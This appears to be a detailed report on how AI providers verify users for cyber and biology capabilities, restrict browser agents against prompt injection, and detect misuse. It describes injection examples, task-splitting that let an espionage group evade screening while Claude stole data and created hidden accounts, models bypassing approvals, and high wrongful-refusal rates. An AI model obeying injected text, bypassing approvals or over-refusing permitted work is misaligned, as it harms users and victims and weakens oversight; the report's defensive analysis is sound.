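| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
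| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Only customers who already had approval |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

An organisation that wants GPT-6 Cyber needs OpenAI's approval for that model as well as for Red. Its API requests must come from approved network addresses, which makes a stolen credential much less useful. If the project has zero data retention, meaning OpenAI doesn't keep its requests and outputs, the organisation must also set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

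"Reduced refusals" can mean very different things, because OpenAI can block a request through a separate screening system or through the model's own refusal. With Blue, OpenAI removed the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's own training in place. It measured how often each set-up completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits (attacks that use a software flaw) or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

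Blue was therefore nearly useless for this kind of work. But the test requests were deliberately difficult, and Blue may help much more with malware analysis and incident response, the uses OpenAI recommends it for.

Blue has also fallen behind OpenAI's newer models. In August it covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI described as state of the art in cybersecurity, but it doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI is working on adding this. Until it does, an individual with Blue has to choose between OpenAI's best models and fewer refusals.

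### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's cyber programme had one level of access until October 2026. It now has three, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and each includes the company's Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
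| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every applicant must verify their identity or business, describe their work and accept the programme's terms. Some activities are prohibited in all three tiers, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Applicants for the two higher tiers must also attest to security measures such as background checks, company-controlled devices and controls on outgoing network traffic, so Anthropic relies partly on the customer's word.

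The caps on users reduce the risk of leaks. If each user has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, a full Red Team group of 75 has about a 7% chance of at least one leak, and a full Specialized group of 25 has about 2.5%. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator of the organisation counts as a user, and an organisation that exceeds its cap loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

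Anthropic also requires data retention, which lets it look for misuse after approving a customer. By default, people must be able to review requests that its automated systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic is developing a third option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, customers using it will by default do any human review themselves. This protects a bank's secrets, for example, but would be a poor way to catch misuse directed by a customer's own managers.

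Anthropic works with the US government to review every applicant for the Specialized Access tier in depth. Members of Project Glasswing, the restricted preview of Mythos, move into this tier without a new review for current models.

### Programmes for biology

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program also limits some biology capabilities to verified users. When Fable 5.1 was released to the public in September 2026, it passed questions about life-science research and development to the company's Opus models, while vetted scientists could ask Mythos 5.1. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants by then. Anthropic says researchers can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

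Approval in cyber doesn't carry over to biology, or vice versa. A penetration tester in the cyber programme is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards. This makes sense because Anthropic can't judge from a computer security certificate whether someone can handle a biological virus safely.

OpenAI has a similar scheme for biology, open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among the factors the company considers. OpenAI also concedes there that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

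### An independent penetration tester

A penetration tester who works alone for paying clients can apply to OpenAI for Blue as an individual, but Blue doesn't suit the job. OpenAI gives penetration testing of production systems, meaning those in live use, as an example of a request that GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses with Blue. The tester can't apply for Red without an approved business or enterprise organisation.

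OpenAI's terms for Daybreak are also hard to apply to client work. They allow its use on systems that the user is "explicitly authorized to test", which seems to include a client's systems. But they prohibit extending Daybreak to customers or customer-facing workflows, and OpenAI directs firms that want to do so to a partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes that programme as covering "customer engagements". A tester who uses Daybreak privately and gives the client only a report might comply with the ordinary terms, but would be wise to ask OpenAI first.

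Anthropic is clearer about this but just as restrictive. Defense Access lets an individual look for flaws through bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders who report them, but not test systems for a client. Client testing requires a firm with Red Team Access and then a second approval for external use.

A one-person firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has one strong credential in its own name, such as accreditation from an industry body like CREST or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Without such a credential, the firm needs at least two testers with certifications in offensive security, so someone working alone can't qualify regardless of skill.

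Once the firm has Red Team Access, the tester can apply to offer a "managed service", in which the client gets only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed and never prompts Claude or sees its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week. If it met its targets, the two approvals would take around three weeks in total, a long wait for a tester whose next job starts within days.

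### A bank's security team

A bank can apply more easily because it already has most of the paperwork. Its administrator applies to OpenAI and, if approved, turns Daybreak on for internal projects. The bank must not enable Daybreak for any project that serves its customers, such as a chatbot on its website. Most of its security staff would start with Blue, while the in-house red team, which attacks the bank's own systems, would ask for Red. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* let organisations skip the account-security setting required of individuals if they attested that their single sign-on resists phishing.

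At Anthropic, the same bank could expect Defense Access within a couple of days. The red team would have to prove that the bank has a security programme, and the cybersecurity section of the bank's latest annual report would be enough. The team would also have to name its leader, give its approximate size, show relevant skills and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A bank that operates critical infrastructure would also have to show its listing in a registry for its sector.

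The bank doesn't qualify for Specialized Access just by running such infrastructure. It would have to show that it tests systems like those that transfer money between banks, and that Red Team Access doesn't cover that testing.

If the bank hires the independent tester, it can't share its own access with them. OpenAI prohibits sharing Daybreak with third parties. Anthropic wants outside testers to apply through their own firm, and lets a bank add only members of the red team named in its application. These rules keep approved access from spreading through contractors, one of whom reportedly helped outsiders reach Mythos Preview.

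### Who gets left out

Both companies find an established organisation easier to trust than a lone expert. A bank has authority over the systems it tests, and its regulator and auditors check that it exists. An independent tester relies on authorisations from clients, which are harder for a provider to confirm and easier to forge. But outside researchers find important flaws, including several in Meta's Muse, and some of the best researchers work alone.

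A strict check can turn away many honest people for each attacker it stops. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 of whom plan attacks, and the reviewers reject 90% of the attackers and 10% of everyone else. They stop nine attackers and wrongly turn away 999 other people, or 111 for each attacker stopped. That might be justified for a model that can break into power stations, but it would not be for an agent that might do only minor harm, such as ordering too much paper.

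Some applicants can't change what disqualifies them. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reports that OpenAI was also tightening restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions". According to the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers whether local law could compel an applicant to hand over its access, and whether somebody could divert the capabilities to another use. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, whereas OpenAI lists defence and law-enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users.

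Anthropic lets applicants who fail apply again after seven days with better evidence. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt at the identity check, but its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant whom Persona's software wrongly fails may never find out why.

### Results so far

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that the company had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces, with thousands of defenders among them, by 3 September 2026. That day OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, giving priority to defenders with small budgets, such as water utilities and community banks. Partners were offering more than 35 products and services built on Daybreak's models, so some defenders can benefit from the models through a supplier that OpenAI has vetted, presumably without applying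 themselves.

The number of approvals shows that Daybreak is more than a tiny pilot, but it is weak evidence that verification works. Judging that would require knowing how many applicants OpenAI rejected, how many of those rejected were honest, and how often approved users misused their access.

There is more evidence on wrongful refusals, which were common enough to shape both programmes. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Verification didn't always help. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then OpenAI's most permissive model, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test, and security researchers complained about its persistent refusals. Anthropic still warns approved users that its safeguards may block some permitted work.

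Anthropic has also reduced wrongful refusals for people who never apply for restricted capabilities. It expected Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session than Fable 5's earlier ones. Part of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the public model look for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Its newer biology safeguards intervene 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology than those it launched with Fable 5.

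Anthropic chose to start with a very broad biology filter. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* argues that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Most users were probably better off with the broad filter than with a delay, but biologists bore most of the burden.

### A verification fault and moving deadlines

OpenAI has admitted to at least one failure in its own checks, a technical issue in the verification process for Daybreak Blue. "This was our error," it wrote. OpenAI corrected the issue and removed access from the affected individual accounts. Those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

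OpenAI didn't describe the fault, but it withdrew access and asked people to verify again, so its system had probably approved some accounts without a proper check. If so, some users had reduced safeguards for a time without being properly verified, and legitimate researchers among them then lost tools they relied on.

OpenAI also seems to have pushed back its deadline for hardware keys by a month. From 1 June 2026, it required individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security, which also accepted passkeys stored in software. In August it announced that every individual in Daybreak would need a hardware key from 1 September, which was mostly a tightening of the June rule. However, its current instructions give existing users until 1 October.

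OpenAI had introduced the rule to protect accounts with unusually dangerous capabilities, but the month's delay let some of them continue without that protection. The delay was short, and people needed time to buy security keys. Anthropic's next deadline is 15 December 2026, when Defense Access will begin requiring phishing-resistant sign-in methods and stop accepting long-lived API keys.

### Passports, selfies and Persona

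Anthropic also uses Persona, both in its cyber programme and elsewhere. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to verify themselves to access certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. They need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies or digital IDs. Someone verifying an organisation must provide the same personal documents and the organisation's registration details.

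Users objected when Anthropic introduced these checks in April 2026. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that users feared the company would store their data and use it for other purposes. The dispute grew in June, when Anthropic changed its privacy policy to cover ID scans, selfies and a template of the user's facial geometry. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) adds that users had criticised Persona for retaining data and for its ties to the investor Peter Thiel.

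Anthropic replied that it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and doesn't train models on it. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic looks at them only when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal. A spokesman, Michael Aciman, told reporters that the June change affected a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal.

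The reply deals well with the fear that Anthropic will train models on people's faces, but it does less for users who worry that the record exists at all. Persona could suffer a breach, and users can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. Anthropic also acknowledges that it may have to disclose data in response to valid legal demands. OpenAI sends its individual Daybreak applicants to Persona too, so one company holds identity documents for both providers' users, including many people with access to powerful hacking tools.

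It is reasonable to require identification from someone who wants a model that writes exploits. The requirement is harder to justify for ordinary users who trigger an integrity check, especially since Anthropic doesn't say precisely what triggers one. Journalists and dissidents may have good reasons to use an AI model without showing a passport, and some of them will not use one if a passport is required.

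### What triggers a check

Most of these checks apply to hazardous fields. Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program cover hacking, and the two biology programmes cover work that could help someone make a weapon. Other checks have different triggers. Anthropic may check an account it has flagged, and its *Expanding support for scientists* describes a verification form for a research subscription. OpenAI's organisation verification unlocks particular API products, features and models. It is probably the oldest check still in use, since Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* dates OpenAI's announcement of government-ID checks to April 2025.

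Neither company's published rules require an identity check because of autonomous use, such as an agent running unattended for a week or a customer running 200 agents at once. Anthropic's *Safeguards*, the index to its help articles on safety, lists pages on verifying security professionals and on checking identity, but the only page it lists for agents is the guide to following the usage policy.

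Even in the cyber programmes, approved users can run agents unattended. Codex's command-line version lets them turn Daybreak on for a "headless" request, which a script can send with nobody at the keyboard. Codex's auto-review mode evaluates actions that need elevated permissions and can block destructive ones. In August OpenAI was "strongly encouraging" Daybreak customers to switch from full access to auto-review, but did not require it.

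Anthropic comes closer to setting a condition on autonomous use. Its red-team customers must confirm that a person authorises each test beforehand, and firms that serve clients must review Claude's work before handing it over. Neither rule requires anyone to approve the hundreds of steps an agent may take during a test. The required controls on outgoing traffic may limit agents more, because they can stop an agent from reaching systems outside the test even when nobody is watching.

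Verifying users does little to stop an agent from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest customer. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from "misuse or misalignment", and checking a customer's passport addresses only misuse. Anthropic's testing found that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes bypass approvals.

Providers have good reasons not to demand ID from everyone who runs an agent. A penetration tester can show a certificate and a client's authorisation, but no comparable credential exists for someone who leaves an agent running overnight to order paper. Providers also struggle to measure how long an agent has worked without human input. OpenAI could make auto-review compulsory for Red customers who use Codex without solving either problem, since it already knows who they are and runs the software that would enforce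 it.

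## Building limits into browser and computer-use agents

Even a verified, honest customer's agent can make a mistake or be tricked. Providers deal with these risks mostly by building limits into the agents they sell. Because they run both the model and the software around it, they can make an agent ask before it buys something, keep it off certain websites and hide passwords from it.

These products change quickly. OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, along with its cap of 40 messages a month, and now directs users to ChatGPT Work. It also scheduled its browser, Atlas, to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. ChatGPT Work and Dots use a "cloud browser" that runs on OpenAI's computers, while Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension that works inside the user's own browser.

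### Prompt injection

Many of the limits exist because a model receives its user's request and the text of a web page in the same history, and has no fully reliable way to tell which words come from someone entitled to give it orders. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides an instruction in a page, email or document in the hope that an agent will follow it. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives the example of a to-do list containing an invisible instruction to fetch the user's bank statements and share them. A dishonest stationery seller could hide an instruction in a product description telling the office-supplies agent to forward the firm's latest invoices.

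The attacker doesn't need an account with the provider, so usage policies and identity checks are little help.

Under the Agents Rule of Two, a rule of thumb proposed by Meta, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted text, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or send information out. The office-supplies agent has all three, because it browses sellers' sites, reads the firm's inbox and places orders. The firm therefore has to remove one of these properties or have a person supervise the agent. Most people want a shopping agent to do all three, which helps explain why confirmation prompts are so common.

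### The limits in current agents

| | OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Dots | Anthropic's Claude in Chrome | Meta's Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent browses | A separate browser on OpenAI's computers | The user's own Chrome | A separate virtual machine in the cloud |
| New websites | Asks by default | Depends on the mode; asks before financial sites and cannot open adult or known piracy sites | A separate system, Sentinel, allows the action, blocks it or asks |
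| Purchases and payments | Asks first; Dots leave money transfers to the user | Prohibited | Can require approval |
| Passwords | Hidden from the model if the user signs in through OpenAI's form or 1Password | Hidden from the model if 1Password fills them in | Stored where the agent cannot read them |
| What the user can loosen | Permission for new websites | Most approvals, and the automatic check on actions | Access to each connected service |

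A separate browser is one of the stronger limits. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser does not use the open tabs, cookies or saved passwords in the user's own browser. An injected instruction to open the user's webmail fails unless the user has also signed in to webmail in the cloud browser. Claude in Chrome has no such separation by default, and it takes screenshots of the tabs it works in. Anthropic therefore recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. This works well for people who set one up, but it is less convenient.

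Anthropic's documents conflict on whether Claude in Chrome can make purchases. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits it from making purchases, creating accounts, trading investments or permanently deleting files, whatever the user's settings. But the extension's Chrome Web Store page, *Claude*, says Claude will ask before making a purchase. The table follows the guide, which is more detailed. A firm that wants Claude to order paper through the extension would have to test whether it can.

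ChatGPT Agent used to pause on financial sites to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. Requiring supervision would defeat the purpose of a Dot, which works while its owner is away. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that OpenAI instead makes the user take over for the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password or transferring money.

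Providers have loosened other limits. The agent in Atlas could not download files, but its successor can, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Anthropic's extension could not open financial sites during its 2025 pilot, but now it can if the user gives permission. On 2 December 2026, Dots became able to sign in with a user's saved logins.

Administrators on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can also restrict Claude to a list of approved sites, which employees can't override. If the list contains only three stationery suppliers, an injected instruction to visit an attacker's website fails. But the list would not stop an attacker who hides instructions in a customer review on one of the suppliers' sites.

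### What users can switch off

Claude in Chrome has three modes. In "Manually approve", the user reviews Claude's actions or, in the older side panel, a plan that lists the sites it will visit. In "Automatically approve", the default in the newer side panel, Claude checks each action and blocks any that look unsafe. In "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't pause, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

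Even in that last mode, according to the guide, Claude may not take the prohibited actions, and it needs explicit permission to change its permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website.

OpenAI separates permission to visit a site from permission to take important actions there. Even if a user lets ChatGPT open every website, which OpenAI advises against, the agent should still ask before confirming a booking or making a payment. Businesses can give their workspace agents more freedom, since some apps allow a "Never ask" setting for actions that change data, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business*.

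In *Elevated Risk labels*, OpenAI concedes that the industry has not fully dealt with some risks, especially prompt injection, but defends letting users decide whether to accept them. That is reasonable for an adult who risks only their own money, but less convincing for a firm whose inbox contains its customers' addresses, because those customers have not accepted the risk.

Users can also tighten the limits with OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode, which restricts or disables features that attackers could use to extract data. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* describes its restrictions as deterministic, meaning they do not depend on the model recognising an attack.

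### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the owner of the small firm subscribes to ChatGPT Pro in the US and asks a Dot to buy printer paper. OpenAI has trained the model to observe some of the limits on this purchase, and software enforces others.

1. The Dot asks to open a new supplier's website. OpenAI can enforce this in software because it runs the browser. If the owner has chosen "Auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe, so the limit depends on a model's judgement.
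2. The owner approves a saved login from 1Password. Software sends the password to the browser without showing it to the model.
3. The Dot compares products and fills the basket. It depends largely on its training to ignore any instructions hidden in the product descriptions. As a second line of defence, OpenAI runs a separate check before a Dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).
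4. At the checkout, the Dot asks whether to pay. OpenAI describes it as "designed" to do this, which could mean code, training (as with ChatGPT agent) or both.
5. The owner checks the items, the total and the card in ChatGPT Wallet, and approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or something similar. The payment network then issues a stand-in card number for the purchase.

The last and strongest step is to keep the card number from the agent, as *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes. Even if the Dot skips the question, it has no card number to type in. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* reports that Muse has a similar arrangement through Link, Stripe's payment service, which creates a one-time card for each transaction.

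The wallet protects only purchases that go through it. Many office suppliers keep a customer's card on file or send a monthly invoice, and a Dot stays signed in to a site until the session expires. It could probably place an order there without a new card number, so the owner would be relying on the fourth step. A cautious owner would remove the saved card before letting the Dot sign in, and would also check the delivery address, which isn't among the details Pogorelec lists for review. An injected instruction could send the paper to a different address without changing the items or the total.

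### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic has published attack rates for several versions of its agents:

| Date | Agent | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude's browser extension, pilot version | Anthropic's own attacks, with the agent in autonomous mode | 23.6% before new safeguards, 11.2% after |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen | One attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
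| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| 2026 | Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.8 | A combination of attack techniques known to work | Less than 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | A general test by the security firm Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |

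eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, the source of the pilot's figures, also reports that new safeguards cut the success rate of browser-specific attacks, such as malicious code hidden in form fields, from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran all of these tests in autonomous mode, according to ziyunli's copy of its announcement, *From Piloting Claude for Chrome*. The results therefore measure how often attacks got past the model and its automatic safeguards, without a user who could have refused a suspicious request.

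The number of attempts makes an enormous difference, as the results that VentureBeat reports for Opus 4.6 show. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, an attacker would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.178)¹² ≈ 90%

after only 12 attempts, and almost certainly after 200. The actual figure after 200 was 78.6%, so the attempts were not independent. Some attacks seem to work easily while others fail however often the attacker repeats them. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

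The July rates are much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios and a fall in Gray Swan's rate from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The second result is better evidence of progress because it compares both models on the same test. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 2.3%. That bound may not hold for real attackers, who look for whatever the tests missed.

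Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will find the remaining gap. His point is stronger when a service has many users. If 100,000 agents read a page with a hidden instruction and 0.08% of them follow it, the attacker has taken over 80 agents. But Willison also thinks OpenAI benefits from running a centralised service, because it can monitor all its users for new kinds of attack and respond quickly. This monitoring limits how many people an attack reaches, but it doesn't protect the first victims.

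The improvement probably justifies some of the loosening since 2025. An extension that failed against one attack in nine should not have been allowed to open a bank's website, but one using Opus 5 arguably could be, if it asks permission first. There is still a strong case for limiting what an agent can reach, because these limits work even against attacks that nobody has tested.

### Approval fatigue

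Confirmation prompts help only if people read them. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic figures cited by Techlicious. Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% figure does not by itself show that people were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. If 10 of 1,000 requests would do damage, someone who approves 930 at random will let through about nine of the 10, while a careful reader might also approve 930 but refuse every damaging one. A better measure would be how often people approve requests they should refuse, which a provider could test by inserting harmless fake attacks.

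Still, people would understandably stop reading the approval requests. If the office-supplies agent needs 100 steps and its owner spends 10 seconds on each, the approvals take almost 17 minutes, which is enough time for most people to buy the paper themselves.

Providers have tried three ways of asking users for approval less often. The older Claude side panel asks the user to approve a whole plan, then asks again only before sensitive steps or departures from the plan. Meta lets users limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period. Its executives said they knew that asking about every small action could lead people to approve by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Anthropic's "Automatically approve" goes furthest by having Claude do most of the reviewing.

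Automatic review avoids the lapses in attention that come with boredom, but an attacker might fool the reviewer along with the agent. Anthropic's check has access to the latest screenshot, which may include the injected text. If Claude is repeatedly blocked, it goes back to asking the user about each step, so a person is involved in the cases that look most suspicious. Anthropic recommends supervising closely, or switching to manual approval, for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name. The automatic review also uses more of the subscriber's allowance.

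Meta's reviewer, Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine as its agent, Muse, but separately from it. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta as saying that nothing Muse does "reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it". According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel compares each outgoing action with the policies that authorise such actions. An attacker who takes over Muse therefore still has to get past Sentinel, as long as the two remain separate.

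Confirmation prompts are probably best kept for the few actions that are expensive or hard to undo. A Dot is more likely to get its owner's attention if it asks only once, at the checkout, than if it has already asked 99 times.

### The same model through the API

A developer who builds a browser agent on the API gets the model's trained behavior, such as usually refusing to follow injected instructions, but has to build any software limits separately.

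Some of a product's protection is in its system prompt, the instructions that a provider puts before every conversation. When Anthropic tested how Opus 5 handled harmful requests, the model did better in the company's own app than through the API without a system prompt, because the app's prompt included safety instructions. A developer can write similar instructions, but has to know that they are needed.

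Product limits can also be stricter than the provider's contract. Anthropic's guide bars Claude in Chrome from buying printer paper or trading shares, but the company's usage policy lets an agent built on the API buy paper without approval. A developer could also build an agent that trades shares for its owner, subject to financial law, because the only financial transactions among Anthropic's examples of forbidden agent uses are unauthorised, illegal or fraudulent ones. The restrictions in Claude in Chrome are therefore a poor guide to what people can do with Claude.

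A careful developer can make an agent safer than the finished products. A general browser agent needs many limits because it can open almost any site and click almost anything. The small firm's programmer could instead write an ordering tool whose code allows only one supplier, one delivery address and $200 of spending a week. An attacker who took complete control of the model's output could then order at most $200 of unwanted paper a week, delivered to the firm's own office. OpenAI similarly advises its users to choose a connected app over the browser wherever the app can do the job. But neither provider requires API customers to build an ordering tool this way, so a programmer in a hurry can give the agent a browser and the company credit card.

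## Detecting violations and cutting off accounts

A provider can monitor the requests an API customer's agent sends and close the account, but it can't make the customer build a careful agent. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

### From a flagged request to an appeal

A case can go through six stages, though a provider may skip the milder sanctions if a violation is serious.

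1. **Automated screening.** Safeguard classifiers, which are separate systems that check requests and outputs, look for prohibited content. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal images.
2. **An immediate response.** The provider may block the request or send it to a weaker model.
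3. **Account-level patterns.** Software adds up an account's flags over time and looks for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card.
4. **Human investigation.** Staff review what the software flagged, or follow up a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case that began with a lead from WhatsApp.
5. **A sanction.** Anthropic's policy lets it warn a user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. A provider can also go to court.
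6. **An appeal.** The user asks the provider to reconsider.

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it rerouted some questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, in under 5% of sessions by its own estimate, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. After a backlash, the company promised to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Developers of agents need this notice more than people who are chatting, because without it, a developer whose agent starts making poor decisions at step 60 of 100 would look for the fault in their own code.

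A blocked or rerouted request does not necessarily break the rules. Anthropic states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, which is sensible given how many harmless biology questions its early filters caught. Warnings are more serious, and for API customers, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties them to thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account. A company that serves thousands of people through one account could therefore get a warning because of a few of them.

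OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 described software that tracked each account's violations and sent warnings automatically. Trained reviewers had usually confirmed the individual violations that could lead to termination, and a person reviewed each appeal. A banned Anthropic user can appeal by logging in and filling out a form, and some flagged users can appeal by proving their identity. If Anthropic has put a whole organisation on hold, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review.

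### An espionage campaign disguised as security testing

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of an agent operation that got past screening. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

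The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and only the operators' software kept track of the whole attack.

By the time Anthropic cut the group off, the agents had mapped networks, exploited flaws, collected passwords and used them to move from one system to another. In one example, Claude worked inside a victim's database for two to six hours. It copied account details, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. The human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing this work and approving what to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators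 had to check its results.

Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group's agents made thousands of requests and carried out several operations a second. After detecting the attack, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as it found them. The company does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took.

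Monitoring limited this campaign but did not prevent it. An agent that performs two operations a second completes 7,200 in an hour, so even a fast investigation may come too late for the first victims. Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers and prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Why single requests reveal little about an agent

A single request can contain a lot of evidence, because an agent's software normally sends the whole history each time. The espionage group removed this advantage by giving each agent only part of the job. Even a full history may not show whether the activity is criminal, since authorised testers and criminals often use the same commands.

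The techniques an attacker uses are also a weak guide to the risk an account poses. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. The group stood out because its software linked the stages of an attack with little human help, which the catalogue has no entry for.

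About 80% of the 832 accounts had misused Claude Code. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the share may differ among all the hackers Anthropic bans. Using an agentic tool did not predict a higher risk score, so a provider can't simply treat agent users as more suspicious than people who chat.

Fraud can be just as hard to recognise from one exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of dating apps in which Claude played about three-quarters of the people users could meet. It sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed that the operators were deceiving users and charging them for messages. Other companies' models suggested replies and edited photographs, so no single provider could see the whole operation.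 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also found that some groups use different models for different stages of their work.

Agents also cause more false alarms because they send more requests. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless requests a day has a 63% chance of at least one false flag each day. Judging accounts by their number of flags will therefore penalise heavy users, but if the provider uses the share of requests flagged instead, it will miss a few harmful requests among thousands of harmless ones. It also needs other evidence, such as what the flagged requests have in common.

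### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

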